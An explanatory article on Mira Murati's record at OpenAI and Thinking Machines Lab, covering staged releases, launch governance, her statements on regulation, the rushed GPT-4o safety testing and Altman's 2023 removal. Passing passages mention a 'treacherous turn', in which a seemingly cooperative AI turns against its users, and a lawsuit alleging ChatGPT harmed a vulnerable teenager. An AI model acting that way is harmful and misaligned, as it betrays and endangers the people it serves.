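# Mira Murati on AI deployment, safety and regulation, from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab

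## Who is Mira Murati, and what did she control at OpenAI?

Mira Murati is an Albanian-American engineer and executive who runs Thinking Machines Lab, the artificial intelligence company she launched in February 2025. Before that she spent more than six years at OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. She was its chief technology officer from May 2022 to September 2024 and, for three days in November 2023, its interim chief executive. Few people have had as much practical responsibility for releasing new AI systems to the public. In 2026 the jury in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, heard her recorded testimony about how OpenAI's executives dealt with one another.

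### Her career and titles

Murati was born in Vlorë, Albania, in 1988 and earned a degree in mechanical engineering from Dartmouth College in 2012. She joined Tesla the next year as a product manager on the Model X, then led product and engineering at Leap Motion, an augmented reality start-up, from 2016 to 2018. OpenAI hired her in 2018 as vice president of applied AI and partnerships, a job on the side of the company that turns models into products for outside users.

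Murati took over as OpenAI's chief technology officer on 5 May 2022. Some accounts wrongly say she held the title from 2018, but VentureBeat reported in March 2019 that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, would hold it in the company's new commercial arm. Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, wrote that Murati had already led the research, product and partnership functions for 18 months, so she seems to have had much of the authority since around the end of 2020.

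As chief technology officer, Murati oversaw the research, product and safety teams. She led work on ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E, the video generator Sora, and Codex, which writes computer code. But she did not have the only say in what OpenAI trained or how it sold its products. Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. In the same announcement, Altman made Brockman president and noted that he was busy training OpenAI's flagship systems. Brad Lightcap, the new chief operating officer, was to work with the applied AI teams on commercial strategy.

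BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported six months after Murati resigned that OpenAI had no plan to hire a new chief technology officer. By then, Altman was spending more of his time on research and products, and OpenAI had promoted Mark Chen to chief research officer.

### Iterative deployment, and the case of GPT-3

In her public statements, Murati returns most often to iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps, to limited and then wider groups, so that developers and society learn from real use before stronger systems arrive. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) comes close to a working definition. It describes testing a model for risks before release, starting with a small user base, piloting unfamiliar uses, watching how customers behave and reviewing incidents. OpenAI is supposed to use what it learns at small scale to shape the larger launch.

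OpenAI had tried a cruder version in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model (a system that produces text by predicting the next word). The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version. In May it published one with 345 million parameters and gave the two largest to selected partners in AI and security. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that this would give people time to assess each model, and the effects of its release, before the next one. Murati does not appear among the announcement's authors or in its acknowledgments.

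*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, reports that all four sizes were public within nine months. The scheme's weakness was that OpenAI could hold back the next model but could not recall those it had already released, because anyone who had downloaded the parameters could keep and alter them.

With GPT-3, a much more capable model, OpenAI changed how it provided access. In June 2020 it launched an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to the model and receive text back while the model stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled (OpenAI, 2020). Murati signed the announcement with Brockman and their colleague Peter Welinder, making this the earliest release that carries her name.

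The first users were a private group that included the companies Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI reviewed each application before a customer could release it to the public. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. At this stage, OpenAI could still cut off one customer, forbid a whole category of use or close the service. It was also learning which uses people wanted, which it had admitted it could not predict.

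OpenAI argued that this was "inherently safer" than publishing a model whose access nobody could adjust afterwards. It repeated the passage years later in comments on open model weights to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, so the argument was more than a passing justification. But it was the third of three reasons, after the points that selling access paid for research and that few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves. Safety and revenue were both reasons for the same choice, so nobody can tell from the GPT-3 launch alone which OpenAI would have put first if they had conflicted.

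OpenAI then widened access to GPT-3, and each expansion slightly reduced its power to withdraw that access. In September 2020 OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, so closing a customer's API account would no longer by itself remove the technology from everything built on it. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using the model, which produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI could stop further output but could not retrieve text the model had already produced.

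In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries. It said better safeguards made this possible, including a free content filter and models trained to follow instructions more closely. It still restricted some uses. For example, it prohibited adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material (OpenAI, 2021).

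The lessons, published in March 2022, are the best evidence for the method. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It reported stopping hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, a result that would have been hard to predict.

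The same document also gives reasons against relying too heavily on the method. OpenAI conceded that it had been slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy. It had also filtered GPT-3's training data less strictly than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research object. Its figure of hundreds counts only the people it caught, with no estimate of how many it missed. The control an API offers also depends on keeping the model's parameters secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted service in 2022. Its parameters leaked 12 days later.

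### Who could stop a release

Even when a developer can withdraw a system, someone must have the authority and the will to do it. In 2023, Murati's office was one of several at OpenAI with that authority.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it created a commercial company under the nonprofit to raise the money that large models require (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in that company accepted a cap on their returns. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, published on a Columbia law blog, they also signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern the company and run it for the nonprofit's charitable purposes. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and Murati was not a member. When the board replaced Altman with Murati on 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) described it as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

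When Altman was removed, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but did not control it (Fortune, 2023). Its stake was a minority holding in a subsidiary. It still had practical influence, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, Microsoft held the GPT-3 licence, and the two companies jointly ran the body that reviewed new models.

That body was the deployment safety board, which examined the risks of new models before release. Unlike the nonprofit board, it had no power over who ran OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up its procedures in 2021, before any law required them, and agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review. Staff then prepared a file on each model that reached those levels, recording the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what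 they had done about them. The file could include results from outside evaluators and from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully. GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft also ran its own review of the finished products.

This procedure is formally a check on launches, but its independence is questionable because the companies reviewing a launch also stood to profit from it. In describing the procedure, Microsoft also didn't specify whether an objection from the deployment safety board could stop a launch.

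In December 2023, a month after the board crisis, OpenAI set out the executives' role in safety decisions. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that an advisory group would send safety reports to the executives and the directors. The executives would make decisions, which the directors could reverse. So a chief technology officer could direct the technical work, prepare a model for launch, argue for delay and take part in the decision, but she could not overrule the chief executive or the directors.

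Since 2023, OpenAI has turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh profit alongside a public purpose named in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company.

### Timeline

- 2018: Murati joins OpenAI as vice president of applied AI and partnerships. Musk leaves the nonprofit board in February of that year.
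- February to November 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages.
- June 2020: OpenAI opens GPT-3 to a private group of users through its API.
- May 2022: Murati becomes chief technology officer.
- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- 17 November 2023: the nonprofit board removes Altman and names Murati interim chief executive. She holds the post for three days, and Altman returns later that month.
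- May 2024: OpenAI launches GPT-4o.
- 25 September 2024: Murati announces her resignation, to make time for what Brice (2024) quotes her as calling "my own exploration".
- February 2025: she launches Thinking Machines Lab.
- October 2025: the company announces its first product, Tinker, a tool for customising AI models. OpenAI completes its restructuring the same month.
- May 2026: the jury in Oakland hears her recorded testimony.
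- June 2026: she gives her first major interview in 18 months.
- 15 July 2026: her company publishes Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes as its first model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it.
- During 2026: The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports negotiations that would value the company at $40 billion or more.

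### How far to trust the evidence

Company announcements are reliable evidence of dates, of the terms on which people could use a product, and of the reasons a company wanted the public to hear. They are much weaker evidence of what any one executive thought. Murati shares the byline of the 2020 API announcement with two colleagues. Eight other people wrote the 2022 lessons, and she appears only in a list of more than two dozen people thanked for their comments.

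Interviews record Murati's own words, but she spoke as an officer of OpenAI until September 2024 and has since spoken as the head of another company with products to sell. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, also counted 18 months without a public appearance before June 2026, which was most of the time she was building her own company.

Sworn testimony deserves more weight on questions of fact because a witness who lies risks prosecution, but lawyers choose the questions and the passages a jury hears. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk's lawyers citing Murati, Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Piedmont Exedra reported that three more witnesses, including the former OpenAI safety employee Rosie Campbell, each suggested on the same day that the company was failing its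 mission. Their testimony supports the criticism, but it came from one side of a case in which Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars and Altman's removal.

Press accounts of testimony can also be wrong. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that Murati described Altman as "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* applies the same words to Musk. The first version is almost certainly right, because it also quotes her naming "Sam" as the source of her concern. When reports conflict, her quoted words are more reliable than a reporter's paraphrase.

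Internal messages are useful because people wrote them at the time and mostly didn't expect strangers to read them, but they are fragments. The best known from the trial dates from Altman's brief removal, when he texted Murati to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad". Fortune (2026) reports that she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Her reply is good evidence that she was alarmed, but it does not establish whether she thought the directors had been wrong to remove him.

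## What has she said about releasing and regulating AI, and did the launches match it?

Murati made her case for early release a piece at a time, in interviews and talks. Put together, her statements as OpenAI's chief technology officer amount to this argument:

1. Developers cannot find out in a laboratory how a system will fail or what people will do with it.
2. What they learn from real use lets them make the system, and its successors, safer.
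3. The public can prepare for AI, and share responsibility for it, only by using it.
4. Developers can keep early releases controlled enough that mistakes do little damage.
5. Therefore they should release systems in steps, starting while the systems are still fairly weak.

### The evidence she gave for it

In O'Brien's *OpenAi CTO Talks Shepherding ChatGPT* (2023), an Associated Press interview from April 2023, Murati said that building AI in a lab was not enough because developers need "contact with reality" to see where it breaks. People misused GPT-3 in unforeseen ways, which supports her argument.

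Her best example of learning from use also comes from GPT-3. She told the venture capital firm a16z that OpenAI took customers' requests to the model, paid contractors to give feedback on its answers, and trained it further on that feedback. The resulting models were much better at doing what users wanted, and Murati (2022) called them an important milestone in *Language & Coding Creativity*, an essay for the journal Daedalus. But a model that follows instructions more faithfully can still follow harmful ones, and she also told a16z that safety includes preventing deliberate misuse as well as following a user's intent.

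Murati described OpenAI's controls in an October 2023 Fortune interview, *Who is Mira Murati?* (Robison and Lev-Ram, 2023). OpenAI first red-teamed a new model, then added safeguards and checked what else each one had changed. It started with strict rules that it could relax later. The checks mattered because corrections can backfire. When OpenAI changed the ratio of women to men in DALL-E's training images, it introduced a different bias, because many of the images were sexual. Murati was less confident about predicting a model's new abilities and getting ahead of the risks of releasing it. That is a large concession, because early releases are low-risk only if developers know roughly what they are releasing.

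At Dartmouth College on 8 June 2024, she said that capability and safety "go hand-in-hand" because a smarter system is easier to direct (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). Analytics India Magazine quotes her as adding that developers must build safety in alongside the technology instead of dealing with problems afterwards. Her claim that smarter systems are easier to direct is plausible for ordinary mistakes, since a model has to understand an instruction before it can obey it. It is much less reassuring about the "treacherous turn" she had raised with Fortune eight months earlier, in which a system that has seemed cooperative turns against the people using it, because greater intelligence would make such a system more dangerous.

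The Dartmouth talk drew more attention for Murati's remark that some creative jobs might disappear and "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". Elliott (2024) objected to the remark in the student newspaper, in *OpenAI’s Mira Murati has it all wrong*. Murati had been gentler in her Daedalus essay, where she wrote that image generators would give designers assistants for routine tasks rather than put them out of work. At Dartmouth she still expected AI to expand creative work, and said she could not predict how many jobs people would lose or gain.

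### How specific she was about regulation

Murati's Daedalus essay describes how language models could make misinformation, spam and phishing cheaper to produce, but it proposes no regulation. She called for government involvement in a February 2023 TIME interview, *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated*. Asked whether it was too early for policymakers to step in, she replied, "It's not too early." She said OpenAI was a small group and needed far more input from regulators, governments and everyone else.

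In April she told O'Brien that AI systems should "absolutely" be regulated. She wanted government regulators "very involved" but did not say what they should do. The only mechanism she described was a voluntary one, in which developers of large language models had been agreeing on basic safety standards for deployment.

O'Brien also asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause on building models more powerful than GPT-4. Murati accepted that some of the risks it described were real, but said that signing a letter was not an effective way to build safety mechanisms or coordinate developers, and that some of its statements about OpenAI were untrue. She said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had spent six months solely on developing and releasing GPT-4 safely. She responded more effectively to the letter itself than to its proposal. A government-enforced pause would have been a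 form of coordination, and she did not say whether she would support one.

Murati gave her most detailed answer on regulation in October 2023, when Robison and Lev-Ram asked which one or two rules should come first. She said the most important thing for now was for people to understand the technology. She then singled out AI embedded in infrastructure, such as the electricity system, and models with "dangerous capabilities", for which she said the closest comparison was nuclear weapons. At Dartmouth in June 2024, she again favoured regulating advanced systems where the risk of harm was high.

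Over 16 months, Murati became somewhat clearer about what governments should regulate but remained vague about who would do it and how. In these interviews she did not propose an agency, a licence, a compulsory test or a penalty, or say how a regulator would recognise a dangerous model, so a company could agree with everything she said about regulation without changing any of its launches.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

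According to Murati, OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to make GPT-4 safer. It had already trained GPT-4 and decided to spend six months on that model's safety. She told a16z that one of the main measures was to give ChatGPT to researchers whose feedback would help. Customers had been using the underlying technology through the API for months, and a small trusted group had tried the chatbot. OpenAI wanted more data than that group could provide, so on 30 November it opened ChatGPT to the public as what she called "a research preview, not a product".

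Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to grow as quickly as it did. Within two months it had more than 100 million monthly users. Murati told TIME that there had been "some trepidation" about the release, and told a16z that a week beforehand people at OpenAI had worried the chatbot was not good enough. Staff were already using GPT-4 and found ChatGPT unimpressive by comparison. OpenAI prepared for a significant launch, but she told Robison and Lev-Ram that the preparations became irrelevant within a few hours.

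OpenAI had released the technology in steps, but it expanded access to the chatbot from a small group to the general public almost at once. Murati told a16z that the API and ChatGPT offered fundamentally the same technology but got totally different reactions. This supports her view that developers cannot foresee how people will use a system. It also shows a limit of gradual release, because OpenAI had learned a good deal about the model from the API but very little about what would happen when anyone could talk to it.

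The nonprofit board had even less warning. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified in May 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reported. Helen Toner, another former director, testified that the board learned of the launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

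Both witnesses had reasons to be critical. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Toner had voted to dismiss Altman. It is also not entirely clear which launch Toner meant, because Local News Matters (2026) connects her complaint to "ChatGPT-4". Still, two directors independently said that management did not keep the board informed. Neither appears to have blamed Murati, and Altman, as chief executive, answered to the board. But the testimony matters for Murati's argument, because directors cannot restrain a launch they do not know about.

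### Sora, March 2024

Of the three launches, Sora's best fits Murati's description of gradual release. OpenAI demonstrated the video generator months before the public could use it. In March 2024 Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked Murati whether she would be comfortable releasing it before the American election that November. *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern ahead of OpenAI’s Sora launch* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her reply that OpenAI would not release anything it did not "feel confident on" when it came to the effect on elections. In June she said that Sora still had no release date and that only red-teamers and some content creators had access. OpenAI opened it to the public in December, after the election and Murati's departure.

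Her answers about Sora's training data were much worse. She told Stern that OpenAI had used publicly available and licensed data. When Stern asked whether that included YouTube videos, she said, "I'm actually not sure about that." She was not confident about Facebook or Instagram either, and she declined to go into details when Stern brought up the image library Shutterstock. After the interview, she confirmed that the licensed material included Shutterstock's, according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI’s Mira Murati says she is “not sure” what videos used to train Sora* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that when Bloomberg asked YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, the same question, he suggested asking OpenAI.

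The journalist Kara Swisher returned to the subject in June, in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024), and asked whether Murati should have known. Murati listed broad categories of data but would not name sources, which she called a trade secret that helped OpenAI stay competitive. Her refusal makes her earlier claim not to know harder to believe, although she may really have been unsure about YouTube in March. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with her view that society should share responsibility for AI, because outsiders can't do much to oversee a system when its maker keeps the data sources secret for commercial reasons.

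### GPT-4o, May 2024

On 13 May 2024, Murati hosted the webcast that introduced GPT-4o, OpenAI's first model to handle text, images and speech together, with almost no delay in conversation. OpenAI made the model available to free users as well as subscribers, and Murati told Swisher that people needed to try the newest abilities to understand their potential and limits. Indianapolis Business Journal's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant, citing safety testing* reported that OpenAI postponed the first release of the new voice features by a month.

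The safety testing before GPT-4o's launch is the part of her record that is hardest to reconcile with her statements. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, into a single week. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new procedure for these tests. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

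A member of the team that ran the tests gave a more favourable account. He said a week was enough to complete them, though the schedule was tight and "not the best way to do it". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. The fallback was useful because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had just failed a test, but it did not give evaluators more time to find a problem.

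Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that the testing period was nine days and that staff worked more than 20 hours a day. One anonymous source said safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier models at their request, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the launch date could not change. Sources said OpenAI had chosen that date so the launch would come a day before Google's developer conference.

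According to the same reporting, the safety team had not completed or verified all its work by launch day, though it had preliminarily judged GPT-4o safe to release. A researcher later found that the model might be a "high" risk for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI's policy was not to release any model with a high rating. The company replied that the later tests used a flawed method, that the correct rating was "medium", and that only its safety and readiness processes determined release dates.

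Seven months before this launch, Murati had told Robison and Lev-Ram that the danger of competition was "a race to the bottom on safety", and that each company had to resist the pressure. She thought OpenAI had the right incentives to do so. If the accounts of the Google deadline are right, OpenAI did not resist the pressure in this launch, and Murati enforced the date. She may have had little choice, since she could not overrule Altman. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that September, many teams under her thought it was not ready, and a source told Kahn and colleagues that management overruled them.

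Her record also includes products that OpenAI held back. She told Swisher that the company built Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, in 2022 and still allowed only very limited access to it two years later. This and the reported delays to earlier models suggest that her caution was real but gave way when OpenAI's leaders cared enough about a launch date.

### What the lawsuits added

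In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleged that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The family later amended the complaint, and TIME reported that the new version focused partly on May 2024 guidance under which ChatGPT should not end a conversation about self-harm but must not encourage self-harm. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* does not name Murati. The defendants are OpenAI companies, Altman, and unidentified employees and investors.

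Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), both from June, allege that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. If so, Murati was probably passing on his decision when she refused the extra time. But these are allegations, and both complaints support them partly by reusing the launch-party quotation from the Post's 2024 article. The Lines complaint also quotes Murati accusing Altman of "creating chaos", but that remark concerned how he dealt with executives, so it is not evidence about GPT-4o's tests.

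The short testing period is also hard to link to these cases. OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic dangers into a week, but the Raine case concerns a chatbot's conversations with a vulnerable person over time. More weeks of the same tests might well have missed that problem, although a slower launch could have given OpenAI time to look for it separately.

### The objection to learning in public

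Swisher raised the main objection when she told Murati that technology companies had made the public their "beta tester" and that a carmaker that released a product in that state would face ruinous lawsuits. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence ‘In the Wild’*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that products should stay in the lab until developers have fully tested them and made them safe. On this view, releasing a system to millions of people under commercial pressure is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. Some of them, such as voters who see a fake video, are not users and have not accepted any terms of service.

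Murati replied that all engineering carries risk, including building bridges and cities, and that people manage it by taking responsibility. She said developers could not do this alone, so they had to give others access instead of building "in a vacuum". Jan Leike, a departing safety researcher, had complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". When Swisher raised this, Murati disagreed and pointed to OpenAI's record of deploying its models safely. She wanted AI to develop an established safety discipline like those she had known in aerospace and the car industry.

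She is right that laboratory tests miss some problems, and small trials miss them too. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including at least one such case, while a release to 100 million would harm about 1,000 people. So some problems will become visible only after they have harmed many people.

That makes the objection about consent harder to dismiss, because her reply explains why developers need the information but not why the public should bear the burden of supplying it. Her comparison with aerospace also supports more outside control than OpenAI accepted, since an independent regulator must approve an airliner before it carries passengers. OpenAI could have learned from real use without launching GPT-4o the day before Google's conference. The case for gradual release is strongest when the developer can wait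 for the results of one step before taking the next, but in May 2024 the people running the tests asked for more time and did not get it.

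## What part did she play in Altman's removal and return, and why did she leave?

Murati supplied much of the evidence that OpenAI's directors relied on when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. She took his job when they offered it, and within two days she was working to bring him back. She says she was consistent because she wanted Altman to manage better and never wanted him gone. The documents support much of this, but they also show that she kept her role secret from the staff.

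### Her complaints before the crisis

On 30 September 2022, more than a year before Altman's removal, Murati put her complaints about his management in writing. Field (2026) reported in The Verge article *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she apparently gave him the document herself. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals caused "chaos and churn". She said executives talked about focus but tried to do everything fast because the priorities kept changing. By her account, Altman would tell her that OpenAI was moving too slowly or that someone was failing, but also that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to come to her when he was unsure, rather than let her hear his concerns from other people.

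Some of her complaints were about the product side. She wrote that "doing what the users want is not in the DNA of OpenAI", and that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue, which she said Altman wanted no matter how they reached it. None of the complaints Field quotes is about a dangerous model, although a company that rushes everything is more likely to skip its checks.

In 2023 her criticisms reached the directors, partly through Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was also a director. He described this in sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. The independent directors had asked him, probably through Adam D'Angelo, for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He wrote a 52-page memo and on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever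 thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He did not send Altman the memo because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, including her own review of Altman and, Sutskever thought, texts between Altman and Greg Brockman. She was the only source for some of the claims. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified.

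Murati was also talking to the directors. According to Field, director Helen Toner testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. The directors may therefore have counted Murati and Sutskever as two separate sources on some points for which they had only one.

It is less clear how much Murati knew about where this was heading. Republic World reported Sutskever's trial testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, but could not definitely remember doing so. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that she had approached the board with concerns in the weeks before the dismissal, and Isaac (2024), one of its reporters, wrote that she responded with a note to staff. She has since said that the board asked her for feedback and she gave it. Both accounts could be true, since the directors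 were already collecting evidence from Sutskever.

### The disputed safety review

One section of Sutskever's memo carried the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and the DSB was the deployment safety board. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, also for The Verge, reported Murati's account of what happened:

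1. Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go through the deployment safety board.
2. She checked with Kwon.
3. She found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying were "not the same thing".
4. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she said "No." The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, according to the questions Sutskever was asked in his deposition.

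Murati is a good witness to what each man told her but a weaker one on why their accounts differed, since Altman could have lied, misunderstood Kwon or treated a tentative opinion as final. Sutskever's memo adds little to her account, because all the screenshots in that section came from her. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he conceded that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but nothing that changed his view of the matter.

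On Murati's account the safeguard worked, but only because she doubted what the chief executive had told her and took the trouble to check.

### 16 to 22 November 2023

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, a majority of the nonprofit board, signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive.

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race on Friday when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired, according to an article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). The directors announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft appeared to have had no warning, Fortune (2023) reported, and Brockman and several other important employees resigned within hours.

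The directors seem to have had no settled plan for what came next. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, the other directors were more open to it, and the talks ended very quickly over practical obstacles. He also recalled a meeting where OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, to which Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent.

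By Sunday 19 November, Murati was openly working against Altman's dismissal. The texts Field describes show that she had rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. When the directors issued a statement standing by their decision, she appears to have told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she would not put her name to it.

She and Altman exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. She told him the directors had explained to her why he could not be chief executive. They wanted someone new in the job that night, and it would not be her. She called their choice a "rando twitch guy", meaning Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. In the same exchange she wrote "Sam this is very bad" and said she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", so by then she clearly wanted the directors to back down.

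Altman asked whether it was time to send the directors a letter from the staff. Murati thought it would make no difference. She told him the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can).

On Monday 20 November, Shear was running OpenAI, and Altman and Brockman had agreed to join Microsoft (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". She asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, to keep researchers from leaving for Google DeepMind or Elon Musk.

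Murati's name came first on the petition, a letter from OpenAI staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft and complained, among other things, that the directors had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company".

On Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to Altman's return, and he was chief executive again on Wednesday. Most of those who had voted to dismiss him left the board, and Murati went back to being chief technology officer.

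### Her account and Toner's

Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job and was asking him to lead clearly and not undermine her. Khaleej Times reported that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him. This fits the 2022 document, in which she explained how he could do his job better. Her complaints to the directors need not have been a request to dismiss him.

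Toner remembered Murati as someone who had helped cause the dismissal and then would not stand behind it. In testimony that Field quotes, she called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". Toner said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati was best placed to make the decision look legitimate, by telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it.

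Toner had voted for the dismissal and had reason to blame someone else for its failure. "Passive" is also an odd word for someone who rehired Altman, lobbied Nadella and signed the staff letter first. But Toner's complaint about concealment is strong. Hundreds of employees were deciding whether to threaten to resign over a process Murati had helped start, and her name at the top of the letter suggested she had played no part in it. She could have told them that she had criticised Altman but thought the directors were wrong to remove him.

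In June 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Murati what would have happened if she had not acted. "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded," Murati replied, in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She stood by her feedback to the board and said she had known at every point what she had to do. She regretted not pausing to understand the directors' transition plan and said that, in hindsight, there wasn't one. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* (2026) reported that she would also have pushed harder for information and transparency.

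OpenAI was probably close to collapse, because nearly all its staff were threatening to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them. It is much less certain that it would have collapsed without Murati, since Altman, Nadella and most of the company were pushing in the same direction. She had also helped create the threat she feared. Toner's belief that Murati could have won over the staff is just as hard to test. Sutskever, who knew the staff well, badly misjudged them when he expected them not to feel strongly either way.

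### Altman's defence and the verdict

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, a lawyer asked Murati whether she had found Altman candid and honest by the autumn of 2023. She answered, "Not always," according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. She also agreed that he had undermined her and pitted other executives against each other.

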